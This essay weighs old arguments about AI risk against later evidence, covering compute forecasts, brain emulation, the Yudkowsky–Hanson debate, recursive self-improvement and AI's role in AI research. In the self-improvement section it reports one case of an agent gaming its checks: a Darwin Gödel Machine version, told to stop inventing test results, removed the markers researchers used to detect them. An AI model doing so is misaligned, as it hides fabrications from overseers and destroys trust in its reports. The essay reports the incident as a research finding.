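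The point about energy is clearly right. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for 50 million brains. But computation has been a better guide than energy because deep learning gives fairly predictable returns on it. Training a larger network for longer usually produces a better one, whereas wasting more electricity achieves nothing. Cotra's forecast relied on that pattern, which has held so far. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find a quite different method before the date she forecast, but Alexander argues that they had not done so by early 2026. Yudkowsky also conceded in the essay that general designs had worked better than he expected, as systems such as GPT-3 showed.

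Still, he was right about the central weakness. Nothing special happened when computers passed 10^14, 10^15 or 10^17 operations a second, or when training passed 10^24 operations in total. He knew the temptation from experience. In 1999, as a teenager, he had named 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity. He also noted an old joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did when it settled on 2050.

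The estimates are more useful as a rough limit than as a date. Anyone who thought in 1998 that human-level AI was centuries away had to explain why engineers with as much computing power as a brain, and then a million times as much, would still fail. That was a fair challenge, and the risk argument doesn't depend on a more precise date. If machines will eventually exceed human ability, a twenty-year error in the date changes how long people have to prepare, but not whether the danger is real.

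### How fast a machine could think

Writers on AI risk also used the speed of neurons to argue that machine minds would be extremely fast. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, noting that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire around a hundred times. Even if a transistor switching a billion times a second needed a thousand switches to do the work of one firing, it could do the work of a million firings a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron. A mind that ran 10,000 times as fast as a human's would do a year's worth of human thinking in under an hour.

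The facts about neurons are roughly right, although a few kinds, such as those bats use for echolocation, can fire 1,000 times a second. Neuroscientists infer that the brain can take no more than about 100 sequential steps in the time it needs to recognise something. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of things at each step.

The speed of a computer's components is a poor guide to how fast the whole system works. Commercial language models commonly write about 50 to 200 tokens a second. That is perhaps 10 to 40 times as fast as people read, but only about the rate at which neurons fire, even though the chips' transistors switch billions of times a second. For every token, the chips have to fetch billions of weights from memory and work through dozens of layers in order, and they cannot finish the next token until this one is done.

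On long tasks the advantage has been less clear. In 2024 the research organisation METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast, and with two hours each they scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours each, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent because they made better use of the extra time. Models have since become much better at long tasks, but much of the time on a research project is spent running programs and waiting for experiments, which faster thinking does not shorten.

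The evidence supports the claim that machines can think faster than people, but not that they do so 10,000 times faster. A speedup that large remains possible in principle, since specialised chips already run some models several times faster than usual.

Moravec and Bostrom pointed to another advantage of machines, which has mattered at least as much. A machine can pass on its learned settings exactly, while a person cannot copy a skill into anyone else. Moravec expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge collections of examples under human supervision, and developers to copy the results into many smaller machines. AI companies now do something similar, training a model once and then running thousands of copies, so a project can speed up even when no single copy runs faster.

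### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation takes the comparison between brains and computers literally. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom treated it as a serious route to machine intelligence in a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Its great attraction was that nobody would have to understand intelligence, as long as they could copy the parts of a brain and the connections between them accurately enough. The work has three stages:

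1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices far thinner than a hair and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruction.** Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, which gives a wiring diagram called a connectome. Researchers then have to estimate how strong each connection is and how each type of cell behaves.
3. **Simulation.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons from moment to moment, and links them to a real or simulated body.

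The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, as Carlsmith reports them, run from 10^15 operations a second for a model of whole groups of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. Most people at a workshop they held expected the requirement to lie between 10^18 and 10^25. Reaching 10^18 would take about a thousand H100s, and reaching 10^25 would take more than 6,000 data centres the size of Colossus 2.

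Researchers have got furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to simulate the whole brain with very simple model neurons. When they activated the neurons that sense sugar, the activity spread to those that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. But ready-made controllers moved the legs, so the demonstration does not show that the copied wiring could control a fly's body by itself.

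A mouse's brain is much harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched films, so they could compare the wiring with the activity. The images take up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is roughly 1.5 million times as large as the mapped piece, so images of it at the same resolution would take up about 2.4 million petabytes.

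Later in 2025, a Japanese and American team used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. The team worked out the connections from general data about cell types and brain regions, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to simulating a brain. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and any laptop could run a simple model of them. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts, how the cells respond to chemical signals or how all of this changes with experience. The Blue Brain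 project began in 2005 with plans to simulate a small column of cortex within three years and a whole brain later. It published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015 and never simulated a whole brain.

No one knows yet whether a human brain can be emulated, but deep learning has made emulation irrelevant as a route to powerful AI. This removed one reason for optimism about the goals of such AI, since an emulation of a decent person would presumably have started with that person's values.

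## From apes to humans: brain evolution as evidence of sudden gains

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has nearly the same parts. Yet humans have visited the Moon, while wild chimpanzees survive only where humans leave them room. Yudkowsky thought this contrast was some of the best evidence available about what happens when a mind improves. His argument runs roughly like this:

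1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about five million years ago, by his figure. Evolution needs far longer than that to build much complex new machinery.
2. The human brain must therefore be largely an ape brain, enlarged and adjusted.
3. Those adjustments took the human line from fishing for ants with sticks to building nuclear weapons.
4. So a modest improvement in a mind's design can bring an enormous gain in power.
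5. The same could happen to an AI, and much faster, because engineers can plan and evolution cannot.

In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky (2008) presented the argument from brain evolution as a conversation between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but never seen intelligence. The Skeptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything as complex as a cell. The Skeptic also argues that if early humans can trade ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at it, because they share 95 per cent of the same genes. The Believer suggests that one missing part might make the difference between walking and flying, but can't say which part. Yudkowsky admitted in the comments that he had used knowledge from outside the analogy to choose it. He mainly wanted readers to see how absurd a correct forecast would have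 sounded.

### The sixfold increase

Yudkowsky had put numbers on the comparison in 2002. Citing the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he wrote that brains had tripled in size relative to the body since *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like member of the human line. He added that the human prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and control their behaviour, was twice as large as expected in a primate with a brain that size. Together these made a sixfold increase in five million years. Computing power was then doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years.

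The claim that brain volume tripled between *Australopithecus* and modern humans has held up. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* (2013) gives volumes of about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus africanus* and 1,350 for modern humans. Neanderthals had about 1,500.

The extra doubling is much more doubtful. According to *The prefrontal cortex* (2023), the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann's classic measurements put the prefrontal share of the cortical surface at 29 per cent in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Mariana Gabi, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted neurons instead, and found in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) that the prefrontal region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), also from Herculano-Houzel's group, attributes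 human abilities mainly to the very large total number of neurons.

Part of the dispute is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. The 2013 paper counted only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) reports a count that also included some areas for planning movement and put about 29 per cent of cortical neurons in the region. The result also depends on the tissue. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that the prefrontal share of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. For white matter, which consists of connecting fibres, the figure was 1.7. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, also found the biggest difference in white matter. The human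 prefrontal cortex therefore seems to have gained more in connecting fibres than in its share of neurons.

Yudkowsky's factor of six is probably too high, but correcting it hardly changes his answer. If the prefrontal cortex only grew in proportion to the rest of the brain, the increase was threefold, and computers would have matched it in 2.4 years. Donahue's figure for grey matter gives a 3.6-fold increase, which computers would have matched in 2.8 years.

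The more serious problem is that a computer six times as powerful only runs the same program faster. Yudkowsky granted in 2002 that intelligence is "more software than hardware". By the time of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he thought very little could be learned from brain size, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was almost certainly in the algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce humans, they would have appeared much sooner.

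Herculano-Houzel's view is nearly the opposite, and deep learning has made it more plausible, since networks of much the same design have gained new abilities as they grew. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because a 2014 study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its cortex. Estimates for the human cortex run from 16 to 26 billion, depending on the counting method, according to *Length of the Neurogenic Period* (2021).

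Yudkowsky also argued that evolution had not run into diminishing returns. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better algorithms had only allowed the same thinking with less tissue, brains should have shrunk to save energy. They grew instead, so extra brain tissue must have become more valuable as the algorithms improved. Later stages of human evolution also took no longer than earlier ones. This is fair evidence against steeply falling returns, though he conceded that it gives no usable numbers. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would partly hide any increase in difficulty.

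### The debate with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2008, and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. There they debated whether the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would control a larger share of the new world it created than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the swing meant little, because contrarians usually win such votes.

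Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machines to become far more capable than people. They disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture, or general design, or from its content, the facts, skills and routines it holds. Yudkowsky pictured a small team finding a few deep insights and building "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared a mind to New York. Planners could lay out a better city in the desert, with the subways in the right places, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable for everything already in it.

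In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds were still undiscovered.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others | Brain chemistry could cause this, or clever people having children together. Clever people need not have a design feature that others lack |
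| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Any mind trades accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in ordinary life |
| Humans completely dominate chimpanzees | Humans accumulated culture, thanks to language, free hands and wider travel |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many people can't either, though their brains have the same design. Chimpanzees don't even do simple jobs, because most animals refuse to take orders |
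| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in communication with one another, and no change in the brain |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content | They are a small minority, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

Hanson could have strengthened his reply about test scores by citing Yudkowsky's own view that all healthy people share the same complex mental machinery. Yudkowsky reasoned that a trait that needs many genes working together can't evolve in only part of a species. If so, an average person and a genius have the same basic design, and the difference between them can't be evidence that a new design would help.

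Hanson's reply was weaker when Yudkowsky asked whether chimpanzees would make good scientists if people could domesticate them. He said that many laboratory jobs don't require much intelligence, which is true but avoids the question.

Hanson also had his own reasons for thinking that powerful insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Whatever first distinguished humans made their population grow faster, as farming and industry did later, but didn't immediately let the Earth support more of them. Hanson inferred that all three changes mainly helped innovations spread. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures usually turned out to be old ones rearranged. Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko Yudkowsky admired, had concluded that AI mainly lacked knowledge, and was building Cyc, an enormous hand-written collection of facts.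 Hanson also thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

### From complexity to ten insights

Yudkowsky's emphasis had changed a good deal by 2011. He opened his 2002 paper with the 52 distinct areas in each half of the cortex, as a sign that intelligence rests on a complex set of principles. In 2011 he mentioned the same 52 areas but concluded that the brain "just doesn't really look all that complicated". He said that at least 90 per cent of human DNA was junk, so the brain's design had to be simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. He guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights, and certainly not a thousand.

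These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because ten principles could produce many parts. They do support different expectations, because a small team in a basement might well find ten insights but would have much more trouble designing the large system of specialised parts he described in 2002.

The older paper also gives a good reason to be careful with the comparison to apes. According to Yudkowsky, complex abilities first evolved for other purposes, and general intelligence arose by accident only once all the necessary parts were in place. On that account, the last step could be small because the earlier ones had been large. Engineers who add the same last step to a system without the earlier parts should not expect the same result.

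### Culture

Anthropologists have since developed Hanson's explanation of human success in more detail. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not especially good at solving survival problems on their own, and that they do well because each generation learns what earlier ones discovered, often without knowing why it works, and adds a little. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate a local fern called nardoo but apparently left out steps in the preparation that make it safe, and they died despite eating plenty of it. Their brains were presumably as good as those of the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

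Experiments with children also support Henrich. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees each solved about 68 per cent of the problems about space, quantities and causes. The children solved about 74 per cent of the problems that involved learning from others or understanding their intentions, while the apes solved about 35 per cent.

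A simple calculation shows how a small advantage in learning from others could have large effects. If a group invents one useful technique per generation and passes on a fraction *r* of what it already knows, its stock of techniques levels off at 1/(1 − *r*). A group that passes on 90 per cent ends up with 10 techniques, and one that passes on 99 per cent ends up with 100, without any of its members being ten times as clever.

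Something in the brain still had to change, because apes that grow up among people do not absorb human culture. Yudkowsky's example was Kanzi, whom he called the world's smartest chimpanzee, though Kanzi was a bonobo. As an infant, Kanzi picked up symbols that researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother, and in a later test he carried out unfamiliar spoken requests slightly better than a two-year-old girl, but he didn't go on to do science. A change in the brain is consistent with Henrich's theory that genes and culture evolved together and that culture favored brains that were better at acquiring it.

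If culture explains most of the gap between apes and humans, AI might not be able to repeat the gain, because people already have culture. Yudkowsky considered this objection at length in 2013. He was willing to believe that sharing knowledge was a threshold that humans crossed once, but he doubted that they were far past it. People share what they know slowly, through speech and writing, whereas machines could copy whole skills. The printing press brought large gains long after people could speak and write. He also gave the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and admitted that historical growth rates can't easily settle the question.

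Culture also bears on whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others. A comment under *Surprised by Brains* points out that an improvement in early human brains could not pass to chimpanzees, because genes rarely cross between species. Later innovations such as farming spread partly by imitation, so the first adopters gained less of an advantage. AI developers can hire each other's staff and study each other's papers and products, so in this respect they are more like farmers than like separate species.

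### What larger networks gained

Engineers can now enlarge an artificial neural network and measure how much it improves. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase network size, training data or computing. When data and computing are plentiful, the error is proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of weights. Yudkowsky estimated in 2013 that humans have about four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. Enlarging a network by the same factor reduces its error by about 10% (4^(−0.076) ≈ 0.90).

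A smooth improvement in each step of a task can produce a sudden improvement in the whole, so even a 10 per cent reduction in error might help explain the difference between a chimpanzee and a person. Yudkowsky remarked at Jane Street that dialling 90 per cent of his phone number correctly does not get you 90 per cent of him. If the number has ten digits, someone who gets each digit right half the time will reach him on about one call in a thousand. With 90 per cent accuracy per digit, 35 per cent of calls succeed, and with 99 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent do.

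Many apparent leaps in language models' abilities come from steady improvement that is scored as all or nothing. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that models that seemed to learn arithmetic all at once had been improving steadily, and that the jump disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. This partly supports Yudkowsky's argument for sudden gains, because a little more reliability may decide whether a mind can finish a long piece of work. But developers can often see a jump coming if they measure the separate steps.

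### Where the content came from

Language models have largely confirmed Hanson's view that content matters. They are first trained on trillions of words, most of them written by people, and no developer has found an architecture that makes this training unnecessary.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go without any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of human expertise matter little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to work without it. Because the rules of Go are known and fixed, a program can generate perfect experience by playing against itself, but no program can learn medicine that way. Developers have since extended the method to mathematics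 and programming, where a computer can check the answers, though they generally start from a model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

Hanson was wrong about how machines would get their content. Lenat's staff spent decades entering facts into Cyc by hand, but the leading language models don't depend on it. Yudkowsky was much closer when he said in 2011 that the right AI would simply take the content it needed from the internet. But he expected a few insights to make this possible quickly and with little computing power, and it has taken some of the largest computers ever built.

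### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky thought the differences between people were small compared with the mental machinery they share. If he was right, an AI that reached the level of a weak human performer should soon pass the best one. In practice, the time between the two levels has varied a great deal.

Chess programs took about thirty years to go from the level of a modest club player to beating the world champion. Mac Hack played in tournaments at the lower level in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In Go, Martin Müller, a strong amateur, beat one of the best programs in 1998 after giving it a head start of 29 stones. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol 18 years later.

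AI progressed much faster in mathematics. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of school competition problems. The best language models they tested solved about 7 per cent. A computer science doctoral student who was not especially fond of mathematics solved 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90 per cent. By 2024 OpenAI's o1 solved about 95 per cent of a sample of the problems.

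AI went from nearly useless to the level of a gold medallist in three years, which is fast enough to surprise most people. Yudkowsky's instinct was better here than the history of chess would have suggested. But developers spent vastly more on computing over those years, and several companies made similar progress, so the speed didn't come from one team's insight. Machines also don't cross the human range in everything at once. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov but could only play chess.

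### Scoring the predictions

In 2023, a LessWrong reader scored the predictions made in the debate and put Hanson slightly ahead. Most of those scores still look right at the end of 2026.

| Question | Closer in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will hand-entered knowledge such as Cyc lead to powerful AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before brain emulation? | Yudkowsky, who expected it to | Yudkowsky |
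| Can developers easily reuse what one AI has learned in another? | Hanson, who said yes | Mostly Hanson, since developers often train small models on the answers of large ones |
| Will improvements in design spread between projects? | Hanson, who expected them to | Hanson, though leading companies publish less than they did |
| Will progress depend on huge amounts of computing? | Hanson, who stressed hardware | Hanson, though algorithms have also improved quickly |
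| Does AI need human content? | Undecided | Hanson, for the first stage of training |
| Are a few deep insights enough? | Undecided | Undecided |

Other readers disputed some of these judgments. Several pointed out that one finished language model usually has to learn from another's output, and that the two can't simply pool what they know, as Hanson's picture might suggest they could. Another argued that if someone had sent today's research papers back to 2008, people could have made a lot of progress with the computers of the time. Nobody can test that, but the need for so much hardware may reflect what researchers don't yet know.

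The last question in the table may never have a clear answer. The transformer and training a network to predict text were each a single, fairly simple idea, but making them work at scale took thousands of smaller improvements. Yudkowsky can therefore cite the two ideas as support for his position, while Hanson can cite the improvements.

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project would suddenly get far ahead of everyone else, and events so far have favoured Hanson. Several companies have models of roughly similar ability, and none has gone from obscurity to dominance in a few weeks. Yudkowsky's claim is still open, because it was about an AI able to redesign itself. Hanson never ruled out a sudden lead, and at Jane Street he said that somebody ought to be working on the possibility. He could even imagine one in brain emulation, because a copy of a brain would be useless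 until it was correct, and would then work as well as a person.

The comparison with apes is better evidence that a more capable species can take control than that it will do so quickly. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees over hundreds of thousands of years, and the slow pace didn't help the chimpanzees, who could neither understand what was happening nor copy it. A slow transition to powerful AI would help people only if they used the time to prepare.

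## Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in a system's ability makes it better at producing the next gain. Good argued for the idea in 1965, and in 2002 Yudkowsky used cognitive science to explain why it would be unlike anything in human history. No ape or human has redesigned its own brain, but an AI might be able to, and Yudkowsky's case for a sudden lead rested largely on that possibility. AI companies now measure how much their models contribute to building the next ones, so it is possible to check parts of both arguments.

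### Good's argument

Good fitted the argument into one paragraph. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".
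5. The explosion would leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to invent anything else.

Good's definition requires an ultraintelligent machine to surpass any person at every intellectual activity, so such a machine is good at engineering by definition. His argument therefore does not cover systems that excel at some things and fail at others, as present ones do. The definition also compares the machine with individuals, whereas thousands of people work on a modern chip or AI model, so a machine could outdo every single engineer and still be less capable than a whole industry. This objection is fairly weak, since the owner of one such machine could run many copies of it.

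The real gap is in step 4, because a machine that designs better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Even if it can, the gains might shrink. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the machine after 50 generations is 117 times as good as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, no machine is more than about 21 per cent better than the original.

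Good did not rule this out. Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared recursive self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor, using uranium and graphite bricks. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team let *k* reach 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Without the delay caused by a few neutrons that emerge late, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

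Like a nuclear chain reaction, AI research by AIs could die out, continue at a steady rate or grow explosively, depending on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor would become self-sustaining because he understood uranium. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understands minds well enough to make the same calculation for AI.

### The growth equation

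A simple equation shows how much depends on the size of the returns:

dI/dt = c × I^p

Here I is the system's ability, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and c sets the initial pace. The exponent p determines how strongly the pace depends on current ability. If p is 0, a more able system improves no faster than a less able one. If p is 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, four times as fast. Two opposing effects determine p. Better AI does better research, which raises p, but the easy discoveries run out, which lowers it.

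When p is 1, the solution is exponential growth, I = e^(ct). For any other value, if I starts at 1, it is I = (1 + (1 − p)ct)^(1/(1 − p)). With c = 0.1, ability grows as follows:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation stops applying at some point before time 10, when something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, limits growth. The early rows are more useful for forecasting. At time 2, the explosive case is only about 3 per cent ahead of the slowest one, so it is hard to distinguish the cases using early measurements.

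The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure ability. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve would become a straight line, even though the machine had not changed. Intelligence has no natural unit, so economists usually measure software efficiency instead, meaning how little computing the software needs to reach a given result. They estimate *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

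The two numbers are related by p = 2 − 1/r if AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research it gets out of them. Efficiency E is proportional to R^r, where R is all the research done so far. Under these assumptions, R grows at a rate proportional to E, so dE/dt is proportional to E^(2 − 1/r). This means p is above 1 only if r is.

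Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that r was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which would make p 0.75. In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value gives a p of about 1.17, at which ability would become infinite at about time 60 on the table's scale, instead of time 10. The low end gives a p of −0.5, at which progress keeps slowing down. These estimates also rely on a period when researchers' computing power grew almost every year, so gains attributed to research may have come partly from better hardware. The explosion that Good called unquestionable is therefore about as likely as not, judging by the best available figures, which are poor.

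### Fixed brains and seed AI

People cannot observe their own neurons by introspection, as they can their thoughts. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that someone can remember a birthday party but not how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stored the memory. People also cannot decide to rewire the hippocampus. Human culture has therefore grown while brains stayed much the same. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but it does not improve the design of the brain that learns. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement.

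Evolution was weak in the same sense, since mutation and selection worked no better on early humans than on their ancestors. Evolution is also bad at making changes that require many others at once. The genetic code has 64 three-letter words but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution has almost never reassigned the spare words, because giving one a new meaning would damage proteins throughout the body. A human engineer would change the code and update everything that depended on it.

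Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. It would be capable of strong self-improvement because it could apply whatever it discovered about building minds to itself. He compared the process to a ladder, where the question was whether climbing one rung would reveal enough new improvements to reach the next.

Yudkowsky was more careful about the speed of AI progress than his reputation suggests. He argued that the growth of human culture sets neither a minimum pace for an AI's early progress nor a maximum for its later progress. He expected programmers to do nearly all the work at first, and warned that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of having a seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

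The biology behind this has held up. Drugs, electrodes and practice all change the brain, but nobody has used them to greatly improve a healthy person's brain. But the boundary between weak and strong self-improvement is less sharp than Yudkowsky made it. Writing and mathematics improved how people think as well as what they know. If Henrich is right that culture favoured brains that were better at acquiring it, then culture also improved the brains that produced it, over hundreds of thousands of years.

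No fact about human brains could establish the conclusion by itself. People can't rewrite their neurons, so an AI might have an option they lack, but how much it would gain from using that option again depends on p.

### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought people were bad at programming because nothing like it existed when their brains evolved. He compared a programmer to a painter who has no visual cortex and has to work one dot at a time. He proposed giving an AI a "codic modality", a sense that would let it perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive shapes. An AI with this sense might beat people at programming before it matched them at anything else.

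Language models have no specially built sense for code and read a program as a sequence of tokens, as they would a novel. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase. Yudkowsky was right that programming would be an early strength of AI, but his design for getting there turned out to be irrelevant. His defenders can reply that training may have produced a sense for code without anyone planning it, much as the Othello model learned to represent the board.

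### Understanding its own design

Yudkowsky described a seed AI that would come to understand itself in stages. It would begin by tidying code without changing what the code did. At the highest stage, it would understand how its whole intelligence arose from its source code and stored data, and could invent a new mental process and add it to the ones it had.

Current models can do much of this with source code, and a good one can read, criticise and improve the program that trains it. But most of what a language model knows and does depends on its weights. It can't see them while it runs, and a printout would help it about as much as a list of synapse strengths would help a neurologist. It can study a copy of itself only from the outside, with the tools that human researchers use, for example by predicting which neurons will fire.

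Models also have little introspective access to their own computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two separate pathways, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and had learned to do it separately.

Other experiments have found some self-knowledge in language models. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could, so the first model probably had some information about itself that the records lacked. The advantage did not extend to more complex tasks.

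Lindsey looked for introspection more directly in 2025. He recorded the activity pattern that represents a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected none. This is evidence of a real but unreliable ability to report on current activity, which falls far short of knowing how that activity arises.

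Today's AIs, like humans, largely can't inspect their own minds, so Yudkowsky's expectation that a seed AI could do so has been refuted for present systems. They still help build better AIs by improving the training code, data and experiments, and leaving training to set the new weights. But the process is harder to control, because an AI that can't read its successor's weights has no better guarantee of its successor's goals than people have.

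### Loops that run today

Yudkowsky correctly predicted that a young AI would begin by improving small parts of itself for which programmers could supply a clear measure of success. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and a computer tests them. It made one important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it was speeding up the training of its own components, but the change shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent.

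Jenny Zhang and colleagues went further the same month with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps a collection of the versions that work. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The agent improved its tools and working methods while its language model stayed the same, so this was weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. One version, told to stop inventing test results, cheated by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented results.

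A survey of self-improving systems in September 2026 found bounded loops like these, but none that reliably accelerated.

### AI in the laboratories

A larger loop runs through whole companies, where people use one model to help build the next. The simplest measure is the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI.

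People's estimates of how much AI tools speed up their work deserve suspicion. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. People are presumably no better at judging their own speed now, although the tools have improved a great deal.

Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the same program, which trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test compares models fairly, but the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so it does not show that real training could run 52 times as fast.

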